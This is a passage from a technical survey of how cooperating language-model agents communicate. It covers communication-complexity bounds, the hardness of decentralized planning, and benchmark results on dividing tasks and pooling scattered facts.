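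The protocol does well because averaging barely changes the payoff of a short conversation. Each endpoint of a protocol covers a rectangle of observations and leads to one action, so averaging changes its contribution to the payoff by at most ε. A protocol of k bits has at most 2ᵏ endpoints, so its payoff changes by at most 2ᵏε. The best protocol with CC_a bits therefore still earns at least a − 2^(CC_a)ε in the averaged game. Announcing the classes does at least as well there, because the averaged payoffs depend only on the classes. It earns the same in the original game, because Charlie's action depends only on the classes and averaging preserves the mean payoff for each pair of classes. Setting ε to δ/2^(CC_a) gives the promised payoff of at least a − δ.

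Agents that do not know CC_a can start with ε = ½, calculate the payoff the protocol would achieve, and halve ε until the payoff is high enough. They do not search the averaged game for its best short protocol, which would also work in principle but could take time doubly exponential in 1/ε.

The guarantee is weak for tasks of realistic size. Suppose one bit is enough for the target payoff and the agents accept a margin of 0.1, so ε is 0.05. Even if step 2 always found the largest error, the theorem would allow 400 splits, and each agent would send up to 400 bits. An agent with a billion possible observations can report its observation in 30 bits. The guaranteed length is shorter than a full report only if there are more than 2⁴⁰⁰ possible observations, and the method could never list that many. Language-model agents that have read long documents have that many possible observations, so they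 would need a version of the method that works without a list. On particular tasks, the method may stop much sooner than the theorem guarantees, as it does with the version numbers.

### The price of perfect decisions

For perfect decisions, whether a better method could avoid the exponential number of bits depends on whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that the two differ. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP.

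Suppose the shortest perfect protocol needs CC bits. Bedaywi and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, any polynomial-time method that always finds a perfect protocol must sometimes find one that needs about 2^(CC−2) bits. If CC is 10, that is about 256 bits.

The proof turns communication into graph colouring. Alice and Bob each see one point in a network where some points are joined by lines. They see either the same point or two joined points, and Charlie must say whether the points are the same. The version numbers form such a network, with 1,000 points in a row.

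- Suppose q colours are enough to colour the network so that joined points always differ. Alice can send the colour of her point, and Bob can reply whether his has the same colour. This takes about 1 + log₂ q bits. For the version numbers, "odd" and "even" are the two colours.
- Conversely, any perfect protocol of ℓ bits gives a colouring with at most 2^ℓ colours. Colour each point by the endpoint that the protocol reaches when both agents see that point. If two joined points had the same colour, the mixed pair would also reach that endpoint, and Charlie would give the same answer for points that match and points that differ.

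A fast way to find short perfect protocols would therefore also be a fast way to colour networks with few colours. Marcin Wrochna and Stanislav Živný proved in 2020 that colouring networks is NP-hard even if the method may use exponentially more colours than necessary.

As with the main theorem, the exponential gap appears only when the number of possible observations is enormous, because otherwise a full report is shorter. An earlier result by Rahul Ilango, Bruno Loff and Igor Oliveira is more informative for tasks of ordinary size. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a perfect protocol with fewer than CC + (1 − ε)log₂ n bits, for any fixed ε above 0. A full report from Alice takes about log₂ n bits, so in the worst case a fast method saves almost no bits.

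Both hardness results concern perfect decisions, whereas the main theorem lets the payoff fall short by δ. They don't rule out a fast method that finds much shorter protocols for almost perfect decisions.

### Agreement that comes too soon

Agents could avoid the search by each naming the action they think best in every round until they agree. This works poorly in the version-number example. An agent with a number from 2 to 999 puts the chance of a match at 43% and says "different". An agent with 1 or 1,000 has only one neighbouring number, so it puts the chance at 60% and says "same".

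Suppose both agents have version 400. In the first round, they wrongly agree on "different". Each further round rules out only the lowest and highest numbers still possible, so they keep giving that answer through round 399 and switch to "same" in round 400. By then they have sent 800 bits. They could have reported both numbers in 20 bits, or solved the problem with two bits.

Bedaywi and colleagues call an agreement "lasting" if further rounds could not change it. They use this example to prove that reaching lasting agreement can take a number of rounds proportional to the number of possible observations, even when two bits would be enough for a perfect decision.

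Agents can also reach lasting agreement immediately on a decision that is nearly worthless. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a random number from 0 to 1,023, and Charlie must name the remainder when their sum is divided by 1,024. A right answer scores almost 1, and very slightly more if the answer is 0. Each agent's own number leaves all 1,024 answers equally likely, so both name 0 and never change their minds. They are right once in 1,024 times. Reporting both numbers would take 20 bits and always give the right answer. In this example CC is 20, and by agreeing on 0 the agents get about 2^(−CC/2) of the score they could have had.

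No two-agent example can be much worse than this. If payoffs are never negative, lasting agreement yields a payoff of at least a · 2^(−CC_a/2) for every target a. For N agents the exponent is −CC_a(N − 1)/N, so the guarantee weakens as the number of agents grows.

Natalie Collina and colleagues found a condition under which agreement leads to good decisions. The condition is that whenever the best fixed action falls short of the maximum payoff of 1 by some amount, at least one agent can improve on it by a certain minimum using only its own observation. Bedaywi and colleagues show that a short protocol always exists under this condition. For example, 36 bits are enough with two actions, a target of 0.9 and a minimum improvement of 0.05. Their method therefore works whenever the condition holds, and also in other cases where agreement fails.

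### Planning over many steps

Agents that act repeatedly face a harder problem, because each needs a plan that covers every sequence of observations it might make. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) studies teams of two or more agents that share a payoff but have only partial views of a changing environment. The problem is to decide whether any set of plans reaches a given total payoff within a fixed number of steps, which must be smaller than the number of states. This problem is NEXP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time. Since P and NEXP are known to differ, no polynomial-time method exists, whether or not P equals NP.

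Their proof uses a tiling puzzle. The puzzle has a grid with about a million squares on each side and a few types of tile, with rules about which types may be neighbours. The environment shows each agent one position, and each agent names a tile without knowing the other's position. They lose a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same valid tiling, for example because the positions are next to each other and the tiles don't fit. To be certain of losing nothing, the agents must agree beforehand on a valid tiling of all trillion squares, even though the task has a short description.

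With free messages, the agents could tell each other their positions and choose two tiles that fit. In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) work out in general how messages change the difficulty of planning.

| What the agents observe | No messages, or messages with a cost | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the whole state | P-complete | P-complete |
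| Their observations together reveal the state | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Even together, they see only part of the state | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |

A computer can solve P-complete problems in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and the hardest of these, called PSPACE-complete, probably take more than polynomial time. Planning for a single agent with a partial view is already PSPACE-complete.

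Free messages make planning much easier because sharing every observation is then an optimal policy, so the team can plan like a single agent that sees everything its members see. Pynadath and Tambe assume that messages arrive instantly and without errors. If messages have a cost, the agents must also plan when to send them. The worst case is then no easier than planning without communication, because the cost may be so high that the agents never send anything. Language-model agents spend tokens on every message, so strictly speaking they face this harder problem.

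Finding a nearly optimal plan can be as hard as finding an optimal one, according to a proof cited in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011). But the paper also identifies easier cases. Suppose two rovers want to meet, neither affects how the other moves or what it observes, and their observations together reveal the state. Planning is then NP-complete, which is still easier than the general case. If there is also only one meeting point and every move carries the same penalty, each rover can plan its own route in polynomial time. A developer can thus make planning easier by giving agents tasks that interact as little as possible.

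### Finding a good cheap-talk equilibrium

When agents' interests differ, they need messages that each is willing to send and to believe. Finding a good equilibrium of a cheap-talk game can be intractable, although finding some equilibrium is trivial because babbling always is one. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues prove in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) that it is NP-hard to find an equilibrium whose payoff to the sender is within a certain constant of the best possible, and that the same holds for the two players' total payoff. Even deciding whether any equilibrium gives the sender a higher payoff than babbling does is NP-complete, as is deciding this for the receiver.

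The constant in the proof is only 1/113,792 for payoffs between 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't rule out a fast method that always comes within, say, 1% of the best equilibrium. For the receiver, Babichenko and colleagues prove only that the exact optimum is hard to find.

If the sender can commit to a reporting rule, as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, linear programming finds the best rule quickly. Without commitment, the sender must also be willing to follow the rule in every state. The hardness proof uses this requirement to encode a logic puzzle in the game. Some states represent setting a variable to true or false, and others represent the conditions that the variables must meet. The sender gains by giving the states for one setting their own message, but it incurs a large penalty unless some of the same states share messages with the conditions. The sender therefore has to solve the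 puzzle to do as well as possible.

The proof needs many states, many actions and a sender whose preferences depend on the state. Fast methods exist if the number of states is fixed, if there are only two actions, or if the sender's preferences do not depend on the state. It is not known whether a fast method exists for three actions. With two actions, the sender can recommend the action it prefers in each state, breaking ties in the receiver's favour. If the receiver would follow these recommendations, this is the best equilibrium for the sender, and otherwise babbling is. The component game is this simple. Crawford and Sobel's game has infinitely many states and actions, but its payoffs are regular enough to give a formula. Condorelli and Furlan's learning agents came close to the best equilibrium in that game, but they might not do so when payoffs follow no such pattern.

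### What might escape the worst case

These hardness results all concern the worst case, so a method that fails on contrived tasks may still work on the tasks that agents usually face. The colouring proof, for example, depends on strongly correlated observations, since Alice and Bob only ever see the same point or two joined ones. Bedaywi and colleagues suspect that a similar proof for independent observations would be extremely difficult when each pair of observations has one right action, because it would refute the famous log-rank conjecture. This conjecture holds that the rank of the table of right answers, which a computer can calculate quickly, gives a good estimate of the number of bits required. Fast methods may therefore exist for independent observations.

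Another approach comes from machine learning. Kremer and colleagues showed that if Alice's and Bob's observations are independent and only Alice speaks, she can in effect teach Bob by example. The two agents pick some of Bob's possible observations at random, Alice sends the right answer for each, and Bob generalises to his actual observation. This takes few bits if the answers follow a pattern that is easy to learn. Rahul Jain and Shengyu Zhang extended the approach to correlated observations, but their bound on the number of bits grows with the mutual information between the observations.

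Agents that develop a code by trial and error also need to succeed only on the tasks they train on. But learning can fail when the search is small, as it did for Chauhan and Bera's two robot arms, which had only four values to tell apart.

Letting the agents respond to each other could also help. In the protocol of Bedaywi and colleagues, neither agent's message depends on the other's. This restriction alone can make exponentially many bits necessary, as in the INDEX problem when the table holder has to send its message before it hears the question. Bedaywi and colleagues leave open when protocols with questions and replies can do better than theirs, and how to find good protocols for agents whose interests differ.

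## How does the need to communicate grow as language models divide up a task?

When an input is too long for one language model, developers often split it among several agents, for example by giving each a few chapters of a report. Yao's model counts only the bits the agents exchange. Two agents that each hold half of a long string can find out whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s by exchanging a single bit. But each must first count the 1s in its own half, which takes a language model many steps. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, therefore count steps as well as messages.

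### Agents as points in a graph

The agents are transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer reads its input in parallel but writes its output one token at a time. Each of the w agents receives an equal part of an input of length N. At each step, an agent writes a token for its own reasoning, or sends one to another agent or to all the others. It can receive only one token at a time. One agent, the manager, gives the final answer.

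In the graph of this process, each point is one agent at one step, and each arrow is a token that an agent writes for itself or sends. The graph gives three costs:

- Total computation is the number of points.
- Depth is the length of the longest path, which roughly corresponds to elapsed time.
- The communication budget is the number of points at which an agent sends a message. A broadcast counts once, however many agents read it.

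Using more agents cannot reduce total computation by more than a constant factor, because a single agent could take all their turns one after another. At best, w agents finish about w times sooner than one agent. How close they get depends on the task. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Task | Total computation | Depth | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a key | w | constant | constant |
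| Tracking a changing state | N | N/w + log w | w |
| Following a chain of k facts | wk | k | k |

### Looking up, keeping track and following a chain

Suppose ten agents divide a manual of 1,000 error codes evenly, and all of them know which code to look for. A transformer can simultaneously compare that code with every entry it has read, so each agent searches its 100 entries in a fixed number of steps. The agent that finds the code sends the entry to the manager. With more agents, the team can search a longer manual without taking more time or sending more messages. This is easier than the INDEX problem, in which the table holder may not know the question. For the number of messages to stay constant, agents that find nothing must also stay silent. In the experiments, they instead reply "NOT_FOUND", so the manager reads one reply per agent.

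Counting 1s is an example of tracking a state. Suppose four agents hold two digits each of the string 11100100.

1. Each agent counts its own 1s. The results are even, odd, odd and even.
2. The first agent sends its result to the second, which works out that the first half is odd. The third sends its result to the fourth, which works out that the second half is odd.
3. The second agent sends "odd" to the fourth, which concludes that the total is even.

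The same method works for other changing states, such as the positions of five balls that people keep swapping between five bins. An agent can work out the combined effect of its own swaps without knowing where the balls were before. For a string of 1,024 digits, the formulas give:

| Agents | Steps | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 0 |
| 32 | 37 | 31 |
| 256 | 12 | 255 |
| 1,024 | 11 | 1,023 |

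The first 32 agents account for almost all of the time saved. Going from 256 to 1,024 agents quadruples the number of messages but saves only one step. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that the number of messages must grow in proportion to the number of agents, because changing any agent's part of the string can change the answer.

In the third task, the agents have to combine facts that depend on each other. To answer "Who is the boss of the friend of George?", the manager asks all agents who George's friend is. One of them replies "Anna", and the manager then asks who Anna's boss is. Each fact takes one question and one reply. The agents can't look for the boss until they know the friend is Anna, so extra agents save no time. They add computation, because every agent checks its facts for every question. With ten facts in the chain, 25 agents make 250 checks instead of ten. The benefit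 is that the team can hold more facts than fit into one model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once.

The number of messages is a worst case. If one agent held the whole chain, it could answer alone, but when the relevant facts alternate between two agents, any protocol must exchange at least on the order of k bits.

### Why a fixed number of messages saves no time

Suppose a team can solve a task with at most, say, ten messages, however long the input and however many agents share it. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that a single agent can then solve it in a number of steps that does not grow with the input. Adding agents could therefore reduce the number of sequential steps only by a constant factor.

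To see why, we can split the input until each agent holds a single token. Each agent then processes only its own token and the few in any messages it receives. One transformer with enough layers can compute what all these agents would do while it reads the input in parallel. It then needs only a few more steps to replay the ten messages.

The number of messages must therefore grow if adding agents is to keep reducing the time taken as inputs get longer. For an input of fixed length, a few messages can still save a lot of time. For example, two agents can count the 1s in 1,024 digits in about half the time one agent needs, using one message. The theoretical model also treats reading as instantaneous, but real language models take longer to read longer inputs, so splitting a lookup task may save time in practice.

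Another common approach is to give every agent the complete input and let them vote. This can correct random mistakes but does not divide the work. If each agent may write only on the order of log N tokens, voting needs almost exponentially many agents to determine without error whether the number of 1s in the input is odd or even. N agents that pass on partial results can do this in the same time.

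### Llama models that follow the protocols

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested these protocols mainly on Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, two open models from Meta. A program passed the messages between the agents, and the prompts told each agent what to do. The researchers compared the results with a majority vote among eight agents that each read everything.

In the lookup task, voting did about as well as dividing the work, and sometimes better, for up to about 512 pairs of keys and values, but dividing the work did better on longer lists. When the agents had to find one sentence in a long collection of essays, voting became less accurate as the text got longer, while dividing the work stayed equally accurate. In the counting task, with up to 512 digits, passing on partial results was always the most accurate method, and its lead grew with length. For chains of 4 to 20 facts, asking one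 question at a time was usually better than voting, especially for long chains.

The number of tokens written in sequence mostly followed the theory. It fell as the agents sent more messages and rose with the length of the chain. But in the counting task it increased slightly at the highest levels of communication, because the models repeated the question and explained the procedure at every step.

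The theory also assumes that agents make no mistakes. In the counting task, the final answer is wrong whenever the number of mistakes along the way is odd. If the agents take M steps and each is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the probability of a wrong answer is

(1 − (1 − 2ε)ᴹ) / 2.

For 256 digits combined in groups of four, M is 85. With an error rate of 1% per step, the final answer is wrong 41% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. With an error rate of 0.1%, it is wrong 8% of the time. Groups of sixteen would need only 17 steps, but a model is more likely to miscount sixteen digits than four. The buildup of errors may also explain why voting sometimes did better for chains of only four facts, since each round of questions is another chance to make a mistake.

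### Teams that choose their own protocol

The Llama agents only had to carry out a protocol. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, let agents decide for themselves what to send, to whom, and when to submit an answer. The benchmark has 30 tasks, ten at each of three levels of communication complexity:

- Level I: the agents combine one result from each agent, for example to find the largest number. This takes on the order of w messages for w agents.
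- Level II: neighbouring agents exchange results, for example to calculate a running total. This also takes on the order of w messages.
- Level III: any agent may need information from any other, for example to sort a list. This takes between w log w and w² messages.

Teams had between 2 and 100 agents, which communicated by private message, broadcast or shared files. The input grew with the team, so each agent's share stayed the same size. On average, 36.9% of agents running DeepSeek-V3.1 submitted the right answer, compared with 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. All three are open models. The table shows DeepSeek's success rates.

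| Agents | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 62% | 36% |
| 10 | 69% | 28% | 10% |
| 50 | 38% | 17% | 0% |
| 100 | 41% | 14% | 0% |

No channel was best for every model. DeepSeek did best with broadcasts, and the other two with private messages.

At every level and size, GPT-OSS-120B did worse as a team than as a single agent with the complete input. On Level III tasks for ten agents, the team's success rate was 9%, against 60% for the single agent. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline in large teams to coordination. However, the single agent's success rate on Level I tasks also fell, from 97% with the smallest inputs to 20% with the largest, so longer inputs probably explain much of the teams' decline. The benchmark includes few cases in which developers must split the input. An agent's share averaged 312 tokens, so even 100 shares usually fit into one model's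 context window of 128,000 tokens.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents often gather enough information but fail to combine it. Their analysis of 301 runs, of which 148 failed, supports this only in part:

- In 112 runs, agents submitted an answer before they had heard from enough others. One did so after contacting only 28 of 100 agents.
- In 90 runs, agents submitted different answers.
- In 86 runs, an agent received all the data and still got the answer wrong, for example 619 instead of 620.

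The most frequent problem was that agents submitted answers too early, but they also often exchanged too little information or made poor use of what they exchanged. Some runs had more than one of these problems. Liu and colleagues also point out that DeepSeek's score on Level I rises from 62% to 88% if answers close to the right one count. But an answer can be slightly off because the agent miscalculated or because it never received one of the numbers.

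The number of messages a task requires is a poor predictor of its difficulty. Among the Level I tasks, DeepSeek's agents always found the winner of a vote, but only 6% got a checksum right. The checksum records whether the number of 1s in each binary position is odd or even. One missing or misread number usually makes it wrong, whereas a missing report rarely changes who wins a vote.

The agents usually found a sensible pattern of communication. To find the largest number, they sent their results to one agent, and to sort a list, nearly all of them wrote to each other. On Level III tasks, no team succeeded if one agent received over 1.5 times the average number of messages, while 33% of the other teams succeeded. That agent may have had too much to process, or such agents may have been more common in large teams. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues recommend combining results in several stages so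 that no manager has to read everything.

### Do newer models do better?

Newer models can follow a good protocol reliably on small tasks. Chu and Shen tested Qwen3.5-27B on the INDEX problem with a limit of 64 delivered tokens. The agents were right in all 100 cases when one asked for the entry it needed, but in only 74 when the other agent sent as much of the table as would fit. With a higher limit and a complete table of 1,024 entries sent in a compact code, the reader was still wrong in 3 of 25 cases. It made no mistakes when it could reason at greater length before answering, so more computation can fix some failures to use messages well.

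Stronger reasoning does not necessarily make agents share what they learn. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026) tested several models, including GPT-6-luna, on searches in which agents work together to eliminate wrong hypotheses. Agents that could choose what to report often left out negative results, even though these would have helped the others. With more reasoning effort, GPT-6-luna's agents almost always needed more communication to succeed. They tended to pursue the same promising options, so they had less to tell each other. In one task, the average number of different candidates they tested fell from 25.5 to 11.3.

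### Bidding for the right to speak

If agents send too many useless messages, a developer can put a price on speaking. Fan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Communication*, a paper from the AAAI 2026 conference, do this with an auction in every round:

1. Each agent drafts a message, and a trained network predicts how much it would help the team.
2. The agent's bid is the predicted value, relative to the other drafts, divided by the length of the message. Agents whose drafts are no better than average stay silent.
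3. The auctioneer picks the messages with the highest total bid that fit into the round's token budget.
4. Each winner pays the amount by which its message lowers the total of the other agents' winning bids.

Suppose the budget is 100 tokens. Agent A bids 5 for a message of 60 tokens, B bids 4 for 50 tokens and C bids 3 for 40 tokens. A and C win with a total of 8. Without A, B and C would have won with a total of 7. With A, the only other winning bid is C's 3, so A pays the difference of 4. C pays nothing because, without C, A would still have won and B's message still would not have fit. During training, these payments reduce the agents' rewards, so the agents learn to send a message only when it is worth the payment.

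The table compares the auction with other methods on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school maths problems). All the methods used the same GPT-4 model. In the auction experiments, each agent held only part of the information it needed.

| Method | MMLU accuracy | MMLU tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 84.3% | 0.38 million | 96.2% | 6.2 million |
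| Pruned links between agents | 84.0% | 0.96 million | 95.8% | 7.5 million |
| Debate | 83.7% | 1.5 million | 90.2% | 22 million |
| Single agent | 82.1% | 0.15 million | 85.4% | 3.5 million |

The auction is less than half a percentage point more accurate than its best rival, but it uses fewer tokens. Fan and colleagues also give a lower figure of 0.18 million tokens for MMLU, which fits the averages they report elsewhere. With a budget of 100,000 tokens for all of MMLU, the agents stayed silent 33% to 40% of the time, depending on the subject, but with a million tokens they stayed silent only 3% to 6% of the time.

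Prices seem to help. When Fan and colleagues removed the payments from the agents' rewards, average token use almost doubled and accuracy fell by 7 to 8 percentage points. But accuracy fell further, by 9 to 10 points, when they replaced the predicted values with a simple rule such as bidding in proportion to length. Prices therefore work only if agents can judge what their messages are worth. They did not test the predicted values without an auction, for instance by sending the drafts with the highest values until the budget ran out, so it is unclear how much the auction itself adds.

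The bidding rule is also flawed because bids are already divided by length, so the auctioneer may choose a short message of little value over a long, important one even when either would fit the budget on its own. A 100-token draft with a relative value of 2 gets a bid of 0.02 and loses to a 10-token draft with a relative value of 0.3, which gets 0.03. If the budget is 100 tokens, 90 may go unused. The experiment also does not test honesty between agents with conflicting interests, since all the agents earn the same reward for progress on the task.

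### Sending internal states instead of text

When models exchange internal vectors instead of text, the sender does not have to turn its calculations into words, and the receiver does not have to process those words from the beginning. Liu compares three kinds of internal state. Embeddings, the vectors that stand for individual tokens, carry the least information. Hidden states, the vectors a model calculates in its intermediate layers, also reflect the context. The key-value cache carries the most information. It stores what a model has calculated about every token it has read, so the receiver can look back at the sender's input. These methods are still experimental. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) notes that deployed systems coordinate only in natural language.

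Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, measured how much of a cache the receiver needs. They had the model Qwen3-4B send its cache for a problem to a copy of itself, with parts of the cache blanked out. When the receiver could also read the problem, it solved 88% of GSM8K with 10 of the cache's 288 parts, compared with 92% with all of them. When it could not, its accuracy was still low with 150 parts. Results from an agent that already has the input are therefore weak evidence of how well a channel carries new information. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* likewise found that communication helped when the receiving agent lacked useful context.

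Different models store information differently, so the researchers also trained a translator between the caches of Qwen3 models of different sizes. When the receiver had not seen the input, translated caches led to more accurate answers than text and an earlier cache method in 33 of 36 comparisons. In another test, two agents read documents before the question arrived, and a third answered it. Unlike a summary, a cache covers everything the agent has read. Passing caches worked better than passing text in all three versions of this test. It also worked better than giving the third agent all the documents, which suggests that some of the gain came from training the translator on the task.

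Other methods reduce the amount of data agents send when they transfer caches. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) have agents send a summary of only what the receiver lacks. In early experiments with agents that had different contexts, this was 8.5 times faster than text and increased the number of exactly right answers by 23%. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) sends the cache of a single layer, and *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that agents can leave out part of the cache and largely keep their performance.

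Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested whether receivers use the content of such messages by replacing the sender's internal states with its states from a different problem. On a set of harder maths problems, the original messages raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 percentage points. Messages about the wrong problem still raised it by 8.3 points, so more than half of the gain did not depend on what the sender had worked out about the problem being solved. On GSM8K, receiving any message lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, but the right content recovered 5.2 of these, leaving a net loss of one point. Both effects were reversed with the larger Qwen3-8B, but that test covered only 60 problems, too few to establish the direction of either effect.

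## Do language models with a common goal pool what they hold?

In most of the tasks described so far, language-model agents knew what to look for, such as a table entry, a total or the next fact in a chain. Teams often have to make a decision without knowing which of their facts matter, or even that their colleagues hold different ones. Language models often fail at this even when they share a goal and each holds only a few short facts, so that neither dishonesty nor message length should prevent a good decision.

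### Hidden profiles

The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden profile test in 1985. The facts that every member of a group knows favour a wrong option, but the group can identify the right one by combining the facts that only individual members know. Human groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows and miss the right option.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) gives the example of four village leaders who must choose where to evacuate.

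| Who knows it | Fact |
|---|---|
| Everyone | West City, across a bridge, has hotels stocked with supplies |
| Everyone | East Town, through a tunnel, offers shelter and volunteers |
| Everyone | North Hill has a school without privacy, and a mudslide blocks the walking trails, though there is also a driveway |
| Agent 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
| Agent 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water |
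| Agent 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel |
| Agent 4 | A massive fire is blocking the truck |

The driveway to North Hill is the only way out because the dam will flood the bridge and the stranded truck blocks the tunnel, although North Hill looks worst at first. No single private fact establishes this. The facts are complements, like the two bits that may or may not match, so the agents learn little by exchanging recommendations, but they could find the answer if each stated its fact in one sentence.

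Li and colleagues gave three such tasks to groups of four people, who chatted for up to 15 minutes, and to groups of four GPT-4.1 agents.

| Group | Right before discussion | Right after discussion | Right with all facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

HiddenBench is a benchmark of 65 hidden profiles. Three tasks were written by hand, five were adapted from experiments with people, and GPT-4.1 generated the rest. The benchmark includes a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% when given only their own share. The agents are not told that their information differs.

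Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, agents with scattered information were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1% after discussion, while GPT-5-nano did not improve with discussion. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy with all the facts reliably predicted how well its teams did. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but later experiments with other models found similar failures.

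### Facts that nobody mentions

Li and colleagues tested whether agents fail to share facts or fail to combine them by having every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. On 18 of the tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could therefore combine the facts once they had them. Adding an agent that summarised the discussion after each round raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to only 24.1%, because a summary cannot include facts that nobody has stated.

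Li and colleagues conclude that agents do not consider what the others might know but have not said. Before the private facts come up, the agents agree on the option that the shared facts favour. More successful models more often pointed out that a fact was new to them and asked for others.

Telling agents about the problem helped only partly. On the three original tasks, GPT-4.1 reached 36.7% accuracy when the prompt explained that agents held different information, and 46.7% when it told them to share everything. Longer discussions did not reliably help: accuracy was 23.3% after 15 rounds but 13.3% after 20. The gain from discussion mostly shrank as groups grew, from 35 percentage points with three agents to less than one with seven. The effect of group size is uncertain, however, because most sizes were tested on only five to seven tasks, and the tasks differed between sizes.

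### What a message must preserve

A failed discussion can have several causes, which Chu and Shen separate into three requirements:

- Sufficiency: the format of the messages must preserve what the decision depends on.
- Selection: the sender must choose the relevant facts.
- Utilisation: the reader must use the facts correctly.

They measure sufficiency for agents that send only probabilities. Let Y be the outcome, S what everyone knows, U all the private evidence and P the list of exact probabilities that the agents derive from their own evidence. The reporting loss is

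Δ = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U).

This quantity is how much more uncertain an ideal reader remains after seeing only the probabilities than after seeing all the evidence. It is also the smallest possible increase in the reader's average log loss, a penalty that grows as a forecaster gives a lower probability to what happens.

The loss is zero if the private observations are independent once the outcome and the shared information are known. Suppose a machine has a 50% chance of being faulty. A shared inspection, which is right 75% of the time, indicates a fault, and so do three agents' private sensors, each right 70% of the time. Each agent combines the inspection with its own sensor and reports 87.5%, or odds of 7 to 1. The average of the reports is also 87.5%, which is too low because it doesn't account for the agreement among the three sensors. Multiplying the odds gives 343 to 1, which is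 too high because it counts the inspection three times. The inspection alone gives odds of 3 to 1, so the reader should divide by 3 twice to count it only once, which gives about 38 to 1, or 97.4%.

Chu and Shen's two main test models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, reported the exact probabilities in this task, and the correction recovered the right answer for every pattern of readings. But when agents had to check whether a product's connector, capacity and temperature rating met an order's requirements, corrected probabilities gave the right answer in only 44 of 60 cases, while a reader that received the specifications was right in all 60. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) suggests that agents must learn to recognise their own uncertainty and interpret other agents' uncertainty. But in the product task, even perfectly calibrated agents would lose information by reporting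 only their uncertainty.

To test the measure, Chu and Shen gave each of two agents a sensor reading and one bit of a code that was informative only when combined with the other agent's bit. Across nine versions, the reporting loss, which predicts the extra log loss from pooling probabilities instead of reading all the facts, ranged from 0 to 0.693 nats. The 27B model's extra loss differed from the prediction by at most 0.020 nats. Any agents that calculate perfectly must match the prediction, so this result mainly confirms that the model's calculations were close to perfect. The 9B model often made larger errors. In three versions where the predicted loss fell from 0.393 to 0.074 nats, its measured extra loss rose from 0.150 to 0.375 nats, excluding invalid answers.

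### Choosing facts and using them

In the INDEX problem, agents did better when one asked for the entry it needed than when the other sent a fixed message with as much of the table as would fit. Chu and Shen traced the difference to which entries were sent. With a limit of 64 delivered tokens, the fixed message had room for only seven labelled entries and included the right one in 29 of 100 cases. Each Qwen model still gave 74 correct answers, so many of those were guesses. When everyone knew the query from the start, both methods produced the right answer every time.

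A sender writing in hexadecimal, which uses one character for every four entries, could fit a whole table of up to 64 entries within the limit. Asking first then had no advantage, and both methods were right in all 50 cases tested. This does not contradict the lower bound for INDEX, because 64 tokens can carry far more than 64 bits.

When the 27B model had a complete table of 1,024 entries, its mistakes came from failing to use the information it had, since they disappeared when the cap on its reasoning rose from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. Asking first avoided these mistakes even under the lower cap, but used about eight times as many total tokens because several agents had to reason about what to send.

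Asking also fails when a model omits the query. A third model, Gemma-4-E4B, left it out in 32 of 50 exchanges and answered correctly in 35, slightly fewer than the 37 with the fixed message. It answered correctly in all 16 cases where both the query and the requested entry arrived. Qwen3.5-9B also sometimes omitted the query, and in 17 of the 18 resulting errors the reader gave its wrong answer with complete certainty. Developers therefore cannot rely on the reader to detect missing information.

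The models were small and the tasks synthetic, and in most tests the models chose facts from a list for a program to copy. The experiments show which step failed in each case, but not how often each failure occurs in ordinary conversation. In HiddenBench, accuracy jumped after full disclosure, which suggests that selection is the main problem.

### Memory and the appearance of agreement

Facts can also disappear after agents have stated them. In many systems, a program shortens the discussion and passes it to a final agent that makes the decision. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, tested which facts the shortened version should keep. One rule keeps the facts that the fewest agents stated, since groups tend to neglect them. Another keeps the facts that bear on the decision.

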